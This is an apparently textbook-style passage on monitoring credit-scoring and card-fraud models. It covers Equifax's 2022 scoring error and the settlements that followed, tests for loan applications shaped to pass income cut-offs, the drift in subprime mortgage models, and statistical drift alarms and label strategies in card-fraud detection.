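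Programmers often fix the date in a test so that the correct answer stays the same from day to day. This may be why Equifax's test code contained a fixed date, though the CFPB did not explain the date's purpose. A test that supplies its own date will pass even if the live program has stopped using the current date. Test records should instead be dated relative to the day the test runs, and the test should check that an enquiry made ten days earlier counts as one made in the past month.

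### Scoring the same records with both versions

Paired re-scoring means scoring the same records with two versions of a system and comparing the results record by record. Before a release, the bureau might run 1,000 stored credit records through both the current software and the new version, using the same date for both. If the release is not meant to change scores, there should be no differences, but the fault in the example would produce about 40.

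Paired re-scoring is far more sensitive than the PSI because it compares two scores for the same person. Differences between applicants don't affect the result, and falls in some scores cannot cancel rises in others. It needs no noise limit, because even one unexplained change is worth investigating.

When a release is supposed to change scores, developers can write down beforehand whose scores should change and in which direction. If a new version ignores small medical debts, for instance, only people with such debts should get a different score.

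The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind that Equifax made in 2022, after the event. The company compared the affected scores and attributes with simulated post-correction values to identify whose information had changed. Comparing a small sample before release would have been enough to find the fault, provided the test ran the same code and settings as the live server. If the test system was supposed to have a fixed date, a comparison there might have found nothing wrong.

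Running the old and new software side by side avoids that problem. Both versions receive every live request, but only the old version's scores go to lenders. With 4% of scores affected, the first difference would appear after 25 requests on average.

The bureau should keep both versions running for several weeks, because some faults take time to show. If the program's date had stuck on the day of release, the two versions' results would have matched that day and diverged as the real date moved on. Running two systems costs more and delays every release, so a bureau may want to reserve the method for changes that could affect scores.

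### Checks on attributes

A range check looks for impossible values. With the date stuck at 1 January, an account opened on 1 February would be minus one month old, and the check would catch it unless the program had turned negative ages into zero. The check would miss a 25-month-old account recorded as 23 months old, because 23 months is a possible age.

A freshness check tests whether information is current. In this case, the server could record the date it used for each score and raise an alarm if that was not the current date. A single score would be enough to reveal the fault. Similar checks can confirm that each lender's latest payment file arrived on time. However, someone has to think of each freshness check in advance, whereas paired re-scoring can find faults nobody had imagined.

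### What a lender can check

Lenders that buy scores cannot inspect the bureau's software, but supervisors still expect banks to monitor models they get from vendors. A lender that buys both the credit report and the attributes calculated from it can recalculate a few attributes itself. Equifax's reports were correct but some of the attributes were wrong, so a lender could have found the mismatch by counting the previous month's enquiries in a report and comparing the total with the attribute Equifax supplied.

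If all the errors at the bank in the letter from Senator Warren's office had lowered scores, the average score would have fallen by 1.4 points (18% of scores × 8 points). If individual scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, a comparison of 10,000 applicants in February with 10,000 in March has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the lender could not distinguish the fall from random variation. A lender can also compare scores from different bureaus.

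Suppose the bank also has a second bureau's score for every applicant, and the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error drops to 0.42 points, so the same fall is more than three standard errors. If some scores were too high and others too low, the average gap might not move, and the bank should count unusually large gaps instead. A change in the gap does not show which bureau is at fault, but it gives the bank a reason to ask both.

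### From inquiry to correction

According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, Equifax began to investigate on 22 March, five days after the code change. It partly fixed the problem on 6 April and fully fixed it on 8 April. Equifax's public statements mention only 6 April. By the state's dates, the fault lasted 22 days, 17 of them after the investigation began.

Faster detection would therefore have saved at most five days, while an immediate return to the old software on 22 March would have saved seventeen. It is unclear whether Equifax could have done that, because neither the CFPB nor Pennsylvania explains how soon staff understood the cause or who had the authority to withdraw the new code. They also don't explain what prompted the inquiry, which might have started with an automatic monitor, an employee or a puzzled lender.

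National Mortgage Professional's source said Equifax claimed that its existing controls had contained the problem. That claim is hard to assess, because a fault can be confined to one server without being detected. Equifax later said that moving the server to its new cloud system would add controls and monitoring, but did not describe them.

Lenders heard about the errors only around 20 May, according to the same source, and the matter became widely known in August. Equifax (2022) then said it had been sending updated scores to lenders, and updated data to those that calculate their own. It believed only a small number of people might have received a different credit decision. There is no independent estimate, and the effect of an error depends on each lender's cut-offs. If the cut-off is 660 and scores are 25 points too low, the lender rejects an applicant whose correct score is 670 but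 not one whose correct score is 750.

Correcting a credit score does not undo a loan already made at too high an interest rate. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that compensated their customers, and that dozens did so.

### The settlements

Pennsylvania settled with Equifax in March 2024 for $485,000. Equifax agreed to review and test any code that might harm consumers' scores before releasing it, with its Change Advisory Board taking part where appropriate. It must also train developers, including on how to keep test and live systems separate. New York settled for $725,000 in January 2025, and Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025) lists similar duties on change control and training.

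The CFPB's order, also from January 2025, requires Equifax to review any system change likely to materially affect consumer files or reports before making it. Equifax must also monitor the results of these changes, which is the requirement closest to output monitoring. The CFPB does not prescribe a method, so the value of this duty depends on whether Equifax compares individual scores or only their distribution. The order's $15 million penalty covers the company's handling of consumer disputes as well as the scoring error.

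Equifax settled with all three authorities without admitting wrongdoing. In the class action, it told the court that the error was "at most" a mistake and not wilful, according to Law360's *In Re*. In 2023 the judge dismissed a negligence claim but not the claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible.

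In 2026 the two sides agreed on a $100 million settlement, which the court preliminarily approved on 17 August, as Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports. Everyone who files a valid claim will receive an equal share of what remains after lawyers' fees and other costs, whatever the size of the error. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimate payments of $95 to $280. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax credit score settlement claims are due Dec. 28* (2026), the deadline for opting out or objecting passed on 27 November, and the court will consider final approval on 22 January 2027. Equifax acknowledges the coding error but denies that it broke the law, and the court has not ruled on whether it did.

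## Loan applications shaped to pass the cut-off

A lender's approved model can run correctly and still produce wrong scores if people enter false information. Suppose a lender requires a monthly income of at least €2,500, and an applicant earns €2,450 but the application states €2,520. The software correctly calculates a score from a false figure. The applicant may have changed the figure, or a broker or loan officer who earns a commission on each loan may have. Either way, the output has lost its integrity even though nobody has altered the model. At the hedge fund Two Sigma, by contrast, an employee altered the trading models themselves.

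The checks described so far mostly miss applications shaped to pass the cut-off. Paired re-scoring gives the same score twice, because both versions use the same false income. The PSI barely changes. If a line splits 20,000 applicants in half and 80 of them move from just below it to just above it, the PSI for the two halves is about 0.00006.

### Reported assets just above round numbers

Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found that significantly more mortgage borrowers reported personal assets just above round-number thresholds than just below them. About as many households should own $50,100 as $49,900, so a jump exactly at $50,000 suggests that people report their assets differently around that threshold.

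Borrowers who reported assets above a threshold were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on payments. The average rate in the sample was 20%. The increase was more than 40 points when nobody had verified the assets. Garmaise found misreporting most often in areas with low financial literacy or weak social ties.

Gaps this large imply widespread misreporting. If honest borrowers on both sides of a threshold are equally likely to fall behind, a gap of 25 points would require at least a quarter of the borrowers just above the threshold to have misreported. That minimum assumes that every misreporter fell behind and no honest borrower did. For unverified assets, the minimum would be 40%. Shares this high are possible in a narrow band, but other differences between the borrowers may explain part of the gap.

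### Testing for a jump

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications with stated incomes within €50 of its €2,500 cut-off. If the cut-off did not affect stated incomes, about 500 should fall on each side, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 15.8. The lender finds 580 above and 420 below. The excess of 80 over the expected 500 is about five standard deviations, which chance alone would produce in fewer than one in a million samples.

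This count assumes that honest incomes are equally common in both bands. If they become more common as income rises, the expected number in the upper band might be 520, and the excess would then be 60, or 3.8 standard deviations.

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed a test that allows for such a slope. The analyst draws a histogram with very narrow bars, none of which straddles the line. On each side separately, the analyst then fits a straight line through the tops of the bars, giving most weight to those nearest the cut-off, and reads off the height at the cut-off itself. With f⁺ for the height from above and f⁻ for the height from below, the size of the jump is

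θ = ln f⁺ − ln f⁻

If there is no jump, θ is zero. The test divides the estimate of θ by its standard error. In the example, ignoring any slope, the estimate is ln(580/420) = 0.32 and its standard error is about √(1/580 + 1/420) = 0.064, so the ratio is again about five.

McCrary tried the test on the US House of Representatives. He found no significant jump at 50% in elections to the House, where candidates can hardly fine-tune their share of the vote, but strong evidence of one in votes on bills, where members can coordinate.

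The result depends on how wide a range of data the analyst uses. The method in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2020) smooths the cumulative distribution instead of a histogram, so the analyst no longer has to pick a bar width, but the range still matters. In the paper's test of an eligibility line for Head Start, a US preschool programme, the p-values ranged from 0.18 to 0.98 depending on the settings, though none indicated manipulation. A lender should therefore fix its settings before it looks at the data.

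McCrary also notes that the test can miss changes that go in both directions. Suppose a subsidised loan is open only to people who earn less than €2,500, while an ordinary loan requires at least that much. If 80 applicants overstate their income to get the ordinary loan and 80 understate it to get the subsidised one, the income bands on either side of €2,500 still hold 500 applicants each. Testing each product separately would reveal both groups.

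A small sample can hide a large jump in the number of applications just above the cut-off. With 58 applications just above it and 42 just below, the excess is only 1.6 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval includes a true ratio of two to one. Fitzgerald (2024) reran 45 tests for such jumps from 36 published studies and found that over 44% could not rule out an upward jump of 50%. A lender that wants to show its applications were not shaped to pass has to show that any jump is smaller than a limit it set in advance.

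### Innocent reasons for a cluster

Ordinary rounding can produce the counts in the example. Suppose 80 people who earn slightly less than €2,500 and 80 who earn slightly more all write "2,500". The lower band falls to 420, and the upper band, which includes €2,500 itself, rises to 580. Of those 580 applications, 160 state exactly €2,500, and without them each side has 420. The lender can also look at €2,000 and €3,000, where no rule applies. If similar numbers of applications state exactly those amounts, rounding is the likely cause.

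Round numbers are not in themselves a sign of bad faith. Hu and Kraft (2026), in *The Luxury of Rounding*, treat rounding as a habit and found that borrowers with stronger reasons not to round had worse repayment. The lending platform's interest rates did not reflect this difference.

Product rules cause clusters too, especially in figures that borrowers are free to choose. A buyer who learns that a lender will finance at most 90% of a home's price may borrow exactly 90%. In the subprime mortgage data used in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), about 70% of loans were for exactly 80%, 90% or 95% of the property's value. A cluster at these ratios is weak evidence of dishonesty, unless someone has inflated the value of the house.

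Good advice can have the same effect. If a broker reminds clients to include a genuine second income, some who would have stated €2,450 will correctly state €2,600.

### Finding the cause

| Explanation | Where the extra applications are | Documents | Later defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | On the exact figure, and on other round figures | Close to the stated figure | About as expected |
| Product rule | At the limit, for most brokers | Confirm the figure | About as expected |
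| Honest advice | Wherever the advice reached applicants | Confirm the figure | About as expected |
| Lighter checks above the line | Among loans granted, but not among applications | May confirm the figure | Higher |
| Misreporting | Just above the line, often from a few brokers | Contradict the figure, unless forged | Usually higher |

Document checks give the most direct evidence of whether applicants misstated their details. If 80 of the 580 applicants above the cut-off overstated their income, a random sample of 50 of them should contain about seven who did, and the chance of finding none is below 0.1%. The lender should also check a sample from below the cut-off. If errors are equally common there, careless form-filling is a more likely explanation than an attempt to pass.

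Comparing brokers can help narrow down the cause. If one broker sent 200 of the 1,000 applications and 180 of them fall just above the line, while the other 800 split evenly above and below it, that broker accounts for the entire excess. If about 58% of each broker's applications fall just above the line, a common cause such as rounding or a product rule is more likely. A lender that tests hundreds of brokers will find some unusual ones by chance, so a high count justifies checking that broker's documents but not yet ending the contract.

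Later defaults take longer to become known and are harder to interpret. If the lender rejects everyone below the cut-off, it has no repayment data on them (the selective labels problem), so it has to compare borrowers just above the cut-off with those somewhat further up. Suppose honest borrowers default at 4% and misreporters at 20%, and a group of 580 borrowers containing both has a default rate of 6.2%. Compared with 580 honest borrowers, the gap of 2.2 percentage points is only 1.7 standard errors, so the lender would have to pool several months of loans to distinguish it from chance.

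Higher defaults don't prove that borrowers misreported anything, because lenders may have screened them less carefully. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008) found that subprime loans defaulted more often when a rule of thumb made them easier to sell to investors. They took this as a sign that lenders had screened those borrowers less carefully.

Misreporting can occur even when defaults are low. Mikhed, Raina and colleagues (2023) examined insolvent debtors after a policy change required higher repayments from those above an income cut-off. Some debtors responded by reporting income just below it. These debtors defaulted on their repayment plans less often than others, probably because they had unreported income. Mikhed and colleagues estimate that the manipulation cost creditors 12% to 36% of their total payout per filing. Whether people who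 misreport default more or less often than others depends on what they gain by misreporting.

### Forged documents

Checking an application against a document fails if the document is false too, and generative AI has made convincing payslips cheaper to produce. This weakens any check that relies on how a document looks. Staff or software can still test whether the figures on a payslip add up, whether the salary matches deposits in the bank account, and whether the same document has appeared under several names. Confirmation from the employer, the tax authority or the bank is stronger evidence if the lender finds the contact details itself, though it may need consent to request it.

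Software that looks for forged payslips can flag more genuine ones than forged ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 payslips are forged, and the software flags 90% of the forgeries and 2% of the genuine payslips. It flags 90 forged payslips and 198 genuine ones, so more than two thirds of the people it flags are honest. A person should therefore confirm the income at its source before the lender refuses anyone, and the checker's pay should not depend on whether the loan is approved.

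The density test is still useful when applicants forge documents, because it doesn't rely on them. A forged payslip may match a false income of €2,520, but the application still adds to the cluster above the cut-off.

False information can also enter a loan's records after the borrower has applied. In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) found false statements about borrowers' housing equity in 7% to 14% of the mortgages that intermediaries sold. Those loans defaulted 70% more often than similar ones. The false statements probably arose late in the chain between lender and investor, so checking the original application might not have revealed them. A buyer would have to compare the data it receives with the lender's original records.

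Once a lender has verified figures, it should rescore the affected applications with them. Retraining on the false figures would penalise honest people. In the example, a retrained model would associate stated incomes just above €2,500 with a 6.2% default rate, and the lender would charge the 500 honest applicants more or refuse them because of the other 80. Garmaise similarly found that adding threshold effects to a risk model helped identify more borrowers who would fall behind, but also misclassified some safe loans. It is therefore better to use closeness to a threshold to choose which applications to verify than to lower scores. Card fraudsters also adapt to the bank's detector.

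### When lenders stopped looking beyond the reported figures

A model can go wrong even when every figure in an application is true, if lenders change how they choose among applicants with the same figures. Rajan and colleagues studied this in US subprime mortgages, loans to people with recent credit problems. Lenders securitised (sold to investors) about 30% of these loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

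Investors priced the loans on reported figures such as the borrower's credit score and the ratio of the loan to the home's value. A lender that kept its loans also had reason to find out what these figures left out. University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives the examples of the borrower's job security and upcoming large expenses. A lender that sold the loan had little reason to collect such information because it could not prove it to the buyer. In the journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), Rajan and colleagues add that lenders gained an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported figures even when unreported information pointed to a weaker borrower.

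The credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained 3% of the variation in interest rates between borrowers in 1997 and 50% in 2006.

To measure the effect on default predictions, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic model to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000. The model predicted default within 24 months from inputs that included the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and level of documentation. They then applied it unchanged to later loans. The last two columns below come from separate models refitted each year. Low-documentation borrowers gave no proof of income.

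| Year of loan | Predicted defaults, frozen model | Actual defaults | Shortfall, points | Shortfall after refitting, full documentation | Shortfall after refitting, low documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 | 5.9 | 10.6 |
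| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 | 9.8 | 20.1 |

The predicted default rate halved between 2001 and 2004, probably in part because the average credit score rose from 611 to 639. A lender that watched only its scores would have concluded that its borrowers were getting safer. This was concept drift, and the lender could measure its size only from loan outcomes.

The pattern of errors supports this explanation. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and, from 2003, for those with little documentation, where a lender's own enquiries matter most. As a control, Rajan and colleagues predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000 with models fitted to the years before, when lenders still sold relatively few loans, and the shortfall was only about one point.

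Falling house prices explain part of the later errors. For all loans together, refitting the model each year left a shortfall of 8.3 points in 2005 and 15.1 in 2006. When Rajan and colleagues also gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the following two years, the shortfalls fell to 4.9 and 6.1 points. Nobody could have known those changes when making the loans. State averages can miss steeper local falls, so weaker screening may not explain all of the remaining shortfall.

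Refitting would also have helped less in practice than in the study because of label delay. The study's model for 2006 used the outcomes of loans made up to the end of 2005, some of which lenders would not yet have known. Falsified income is another possible cause. *Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) estimates that it may account for about half of the unexplained difference in performance between low- and full-documentation loans.

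A lender can watch for this kind of change by comparing predicted and actual defaults separately for loans it sells and loans it keeps, and for borrowers with verified and unverified incomes. If groups with the same scores start to default at different rates, it can tighten its checks on the group that defaults more before a rebuilt model is ready. In November 2007, when loans made in 2005 and 2006 were already failing, the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60%, as Rajan and colleagues note.

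## Card fraud: alarms on live scores and late answers from investigators

Card fraud changes faster than mortgage lending. When a bank blocks one method, fraudsters try another. They learn within seconds whether a payment went through, while the bank may wait weeks for a customer to report it. Genuine customers also change their behaviour, for example by spending more during holidays. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how investigators at a payments company write rules against new attacks and remove rules that cause too many false alerts. They cannot edit a statistical model this way. The company has to retrain the model on recent payments with known outcomes, of which it has few.

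The scores are available at once, so a bank can start by looking for sudden changes in them.

### Comparing the latest scores with earlier ones

Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro built an early monitor of this kind at Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software, and described it in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (2019). After each payment, the program compares the scores of payments in two windows. The current window holds the latest payments, by default half as many as arrive on an average day. The reference window holds the payments immediately before those, by default three days' worth. For a merchant with 20,000 payments a day, the program compares the latest 10,000 scores with the 60,000 before them.

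It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D. For each score band, let p be the share of reference scores, q the share of current scores and m the average of the two. Then

D = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Suppose 90% of the reference scores are low, 8% medium and 2% high, and the current shares are 88%, 8% and 4%. The share of high scores has doubled, but D is only 0.0025. D would be the same if the two distributions were swapped and the share had halved from 4% to 2%, so D, like the PSI, does not show whether the share rose or fell.

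Because such small values can matter, Pinto and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all earlier values of D instead of using a fixed limit. The program updates this threshold with every payment. This adapts it to the noise in each merchant's scores, but also largely fixes how often the alarm sounds. Even if nothing changes, D will exceed the threshold about 5% of the time, or eleven days in seven months.

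The windows are suited to detecting changes that happen within hours or days. A slow drift hardly affects D because it enters both windows. A week-long attack also no longer raises D after about three and a half days, when both windows contain only payments made during the attack. An alarm should therefore stay open until somebody has explained it, even if D has fallen again.

A daily pattern in the scores can cause an alarm at the same hour every day. Pinto and colleagues suggest comparing each period with the same hours on previous days, though their data did not require this and they did not test it.

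### What the alarm report contains

After an alarm, the program trains a second model to distinguish payments in the current window from those in the reference window, using the fraud score and the fraud model's inputs. The report lists the hundred payments that the second model assigns most confidently to the current window, in order of confidence. It also ranks the inputs that best separate the windows. The program leaves out inputs that follow the passage of time, such as a running transaction number, because they would separate the windows without explaining the alarm.

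To check the list, the program removes the top payments from the current window and recalculates D. If those payments caused the alarm, D should fall faster than when the program removes the same number at random.

Pinto and colleagues name three possible causes of an alarm, which need different responses. An analyst might use the middle columns of the table to tell the causes apart.

| Cause | What the listed payments have in common | What cardholders tell investigators | Response |
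|---|---|---|---|
| A popular sale item | One shop and product, many long-standing customers | They made the payment | Make the model less strict |
| A fraud attack | A few shops, devices or delivery addresses | They did not make it | Make the model stricter |
| A data fault | The same empty field across many shops | Mostly that they made the payment | Repair the software and rescore |

Feedzai tested the monitor on 22 million payments from an on-demand transport company and an online shop. Data scientists who worked with these data every day rated 100 reports, 52 from alarms and 48 from moments when D was close to zero. They rated the alarm reports as significantly more credible (p = 0.037), but did not rate the pattern in the listed payments as significantly clearer (p = 0.22).

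Their ratings separated alarms from quiet moments much better when they also saw the chart of how D fell as the program removed payments. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chart starts at the value of D that defined the alarm.

The results were poor for the online shop, where ratings made without the chart did not differ significantly between alarms and quiet moments (p = 0.37). Pinto and colleagues had lowered the shop's threshold to the 85th percentile, which by itself puts D above it about 15% of the time. In one of the shop's regions, a new fraud model had also moved D to a different level, and the threshold adjusted too slowly because it was based on the whole history. A bank can avoid this delay by restarting the history after every model release.

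*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem at American Express. Its framework uses statistical process control, a family of methods that factories developed to detect when a machine goes out of adjustment. The framework also covers monitoring that continues after a detection.

### An hourly limit or a running total

The control chart is the simplest of these methods. Suppose a fraud model normally flags 100 payments an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, and the bank sets an alarm limit of 130. In a normal hour, the count has a 0.135% chance of exceeding the limit, so the bank gets a false alarm about once every 741 hours, or once a month.

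Suppose a new fraud method raises the average hourly count to 110 and keeps it there. Each hour's count has only a 2.3% chance of exceeding 130, so the alarm takes 44 hours on average. The delay is long because the chart treats each hour separately, so a day of counts around 110 has no more effect than a single one.

A cumulative sum adds up the small excesses. The bank chooses an allowance, here 5, and a threshold, here 50. If x is the latest hourly count, the new total is

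C = max(0, previous C + x − 105)

and the alarm sounds when C exceeds 50. In normal hours the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. Suppose the counts after the change are 112, 108, 117, 104, 111, 115, 109 and 120. The total goes to 7, 10, 22, 21, 27, 37, 41 and 56, so the alarm sounds in the eighth hour, although no count came near 130.

| Average count after the change | Average hours to an alarm, limit of 130 | Average hours to an alarm, cumulative sum |
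|---|---|---|
| 100 (no change) | 741 | About 930 |
| 105 | 161 | 38 |
| 110 | 44 | 10 |
| 120 | 6 | 4 |
| 140 | 1.2 | 2 |

The cumulative sum raises fewer false alarms than the hourly limit and detects small lasting changes about four times as fast. The hourly limit detects large jumps sooner, so a bank may want to run both. The bank should also watch for falls, because a broken data feed can make the model flag too few payments. A second sum that adds up 95 − x detects falls, but running it alongside the first halves the average time between false alarms to about 465 hours.

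These figures assume that hourly counts vary independently around a constant average. Real payments vary with the time of day, the weekday and paydays, so the bank should use the difference between each count and the count it expected for that hour.

### Two hundred charts at once

An overall count can hide a local problem. If fraudsters attack one shop and cause ten extra flags an hour, the total rises by only one standard deviation. The increase is obvious in the shop's own count if the model normally flags one payment there every two hours.

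*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which drift shifted wrongly declined payments from some customer segments to others without increasing the total number of such declines. Neither the overall decline rate nor the total fraud loss triggered an alarm.

Monitoring each segment finds such changes but multiplies the false alarms. If a bank has 200 segments that all behave like the example, a limit of 130 gives 200 × 24 × 0.00135, or six to seven false alarms a day. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, calculate that 81 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 98.4% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In their simulation of 81 tests on overlapping samples, the chance was lower, about 23%, because overlapping tests tend to give false alarms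 together, but this is still far above 5%.

To return to one false alarm a month across all 200 segments, the bank would have to raise the hourly limit to about 144. A lasting rise from 100 to 110 in one segment would then take more than three months to cause an alarm. With cumulative sums, the bank could double the threshold from 50 to 100 and still detect the rise in about 20 hours.

The simulated monitor in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* shows the same conflict. Raising its alarm setting from 3 to 4 lengthened the average delay from 18 batches of payments to 35, and a setting of 5 missed one in five drifts. The right setting depends on what an hour of undetected fraud costs the bank and how many alarms its staff can investigate. If forty segments raise an alarm in the same hour, the alarms probably have a common cause, and the bank should send its staff one case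 instead of forty.

A monitor can also raise fewer false alarms by ignoring changes that do no harm. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to do this by measuring how much several models disagree, though their real-world test used medical data. For loan models, *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tests a cumulative sum that does not react to changes in the overall default rate. It raised no alarms when only the default rate or the mix of loans had changed. But its median delay in detecting one real deterioration was 45 months, compared with 16 for a cumulative sum on the scores.

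*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor for the calibration of predicted probabilities in settings where false alarms are costly. The monitor relies on accumulated evidence, so it can miss a brief fault, and it may raise an alarm when calibration has improved.

### Labels from investigators and customers

None of these alarms shows whether a particular payment was fraudulent. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, the payment terminal first checks details such as the PIN and the balance, and fixed rules then block obvious frauds. Payments that pass both steps go through. A statistical model and rules written by experts then search the completed payments for fraud, and investigators call the holders of the most suspicious cards.

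The investigators' answers, which Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call feedback, arrive quickly but cover few cards. In their tests, the researchers assume that investigators check 100 cards a day, while the larger data set averages about 185,000 payments a day. For most other payments, the company waits to see whether the customer complains. After a set period it treats every undisputed payment as genuine, including frauds that customers overlooked. Feedback can also be wrong if an investigator misjudges a case.

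Feedback is recent, but it covers mainly cards that the model had already scored as suspicious. The delayed labels cover all payments, but they are at least a week old in the main tests, and about 99.8% of them are for genuine payments. If the company put all the labels into one training set, the feedback would have little influence on the model.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore train one model on feedback from the past 15 days and another on delayed labels from eight earlier days. Each is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The final score is the average of the two:

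P(fraud) = ½ P(fraud, feedback model) + ½ P(fraud, delayed model)

A payment that scores 0.9 on one model and 0.5 on the other gets a combined score of 0.7. It ranks below a payment that scores 0.8 on both, so the most urgent alerts are those that both models score highly.

The data consist of more than 75 million online card payments made by European cardholders in 2013 and 2014–15. The table shows how many fraudulent cards each method found, on average, among the 100 that investigators could check in a day.

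| Labels used for training | 2014–15 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and delayed labels, in separate models | 37 | 35 |
| Feedback only | 32 | 32 |
| Every payment from the past week, which no bank could have | 30 | 25 |
| Feedback and delayed labels in one training set | 25 | 22 |
| Delayed labels only | 25 | 21 |

Finding twelve more fraudulent cards a day is a large gain for a change that requires no extra investigators. More recent labels explain only part of the gain. In 2014–15, a model with correct labels for every payment of the past week found 30 cards a day, five more than the model with delayed labels but fewer than either method that trains a separate model on feedback. Training on suspicious payments apparently helps a model rank other suspicious payments.

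The feedback model is much worse at ranking ordinary payments. It scored a random fraud above a random genuine payment 87% of the time, compared with 96% for the model trained on every recent label. This difference matters little if the bank uses the score only to choose 100 cards, but more if the bank also uses it to block payments automatically.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also joined payments from non-consecutive months to create an abrupt drift. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% with the combined method and by 12.5% with delayed labels alone. All these tests replay old payments with known outcomes, so they do not include fraudsters who respond to the new model.

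### Frauds that investigators never check

Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 payments a day and investigators have time for 500 alerts. If 40% of the alerts are correct, the investigators find 200 frauds. The other 800 remain unknown that day, and some are never discovered. In this card version of the selective labels problem, the bank knows that 40% of its alerts are correct but not that its model catches only 20% of frauds.

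Now suppose fraudsters invent a method that the model gives low scores, and use it 500 times a day.

| | Frauds | Alerts checked | Correct alerts | Frauds found | Unknown that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 1,000 | 500 | 40% | 200 | 800 |
| After it | 1,500 | 500 | 40% | 200 | 1,300 |

The investigators' results are the same in both rows, but the share of frauds caught has dropped from 20% to 13%. The bank will learn of the drop only from customers.

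The share of correct alerts can also rise when the model has not improved. When more cards are fraudulent, the 100 most suspicious cards will include more fraudulent ones. In the 2014–15 data, the share peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest.

Frauds are too rare for random checks of payments to find many. At a fraud rate of 0.08%, twenty random checks a day would find one fraud about every two months. If 5% of the payments just below the alert line are fraudulent, twenty checks a day there would find about one a day. These checks would help the bank decide whether to lower the line, but they would miss frauds with very low scores.

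Investigators may also resist these checks. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, considered it unacceptable to make investigators check many uninteresting payments. In the later study, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues add that investigators would ignore such requests because each one takes time from a riskier case. A bank would probably have to set aside staff for these checks.

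Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to cases it underrepresents. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on the feedback, and the number of fraudulent cards found per 100 fell from 32 to 26 in the larger data set. The correction reduced the weight of the most suspicious payments, which were the most useful for training. It worked when they drew the training payments at random from those above €500, because selection then depended only on the amount, not on whether the payment was fraudulent.

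### Letting some blocked payments through

The problem is worse if the bank blocks payments instead of checking them afterwards. A blocked payment never takes place, so no customer can dispute it. Some genuine customers complain about the block, but others use another card, so the bank can't treat the lack of a complaint as evidence of fraud.

Blocked payments also complicate retraining. If the bank leaves them out, the new model gets few examples of the most obvious frauds, but if it labels them all as fraud, the new model will repeat the old one's mistakes. The number of missing outcomes can be very large. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a card issuer that declined about half of all transactions, and gives a fraud rate only for the approved ones.

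A bank can recover some of these outcomes by letting a small random share of the blocked payments through. The fraud model in the earlier illustration blocks about 3,900 payments a day, and on test data 71% of the payments it blocked were fraudulent. At that rate, releasing 1% would let through about 39 payments a day, 28 of them fraudulent. A month of releases would give about 1,180 outcomes, once customers have had time to report the frauds. The standard error would be 1.3 percentage points, so the bank would notice if the model's precision in live use were only 65%.

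With an average fraud of €100, the releases cost about €2,800 a day, or €84,000 a month. The bank should bear this loss and refund the cardholders promptly, since it allowed the payments on purpose. In return, about eleven genuine customers a day can pay without having to use another card. The bank also learns whether its cut-off is in the right place. If the model is stopping over 1,100 genuine payments a day, that information could be worth much more than the releases cost.

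The bank can reduce the loss by releasing a smaller share of the payments with higher scores. For example, it might release 2% of those just above the cut-off and 0.2% of those with the highest scores. It would then count each released payment as 50 payments in the first group and 500 in the second. The estimate becomes less precise because a few payments carry a large weight. The bank could also exclude payments above €1,000, but it would then learn nothing about its errors on those payments.

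Fraudsters may exploit a release scheme by retrying blocked payments. If the bank makes a new random draw for each attempt, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one payment through. The bank should therefore draw once per card and release at most one payment.

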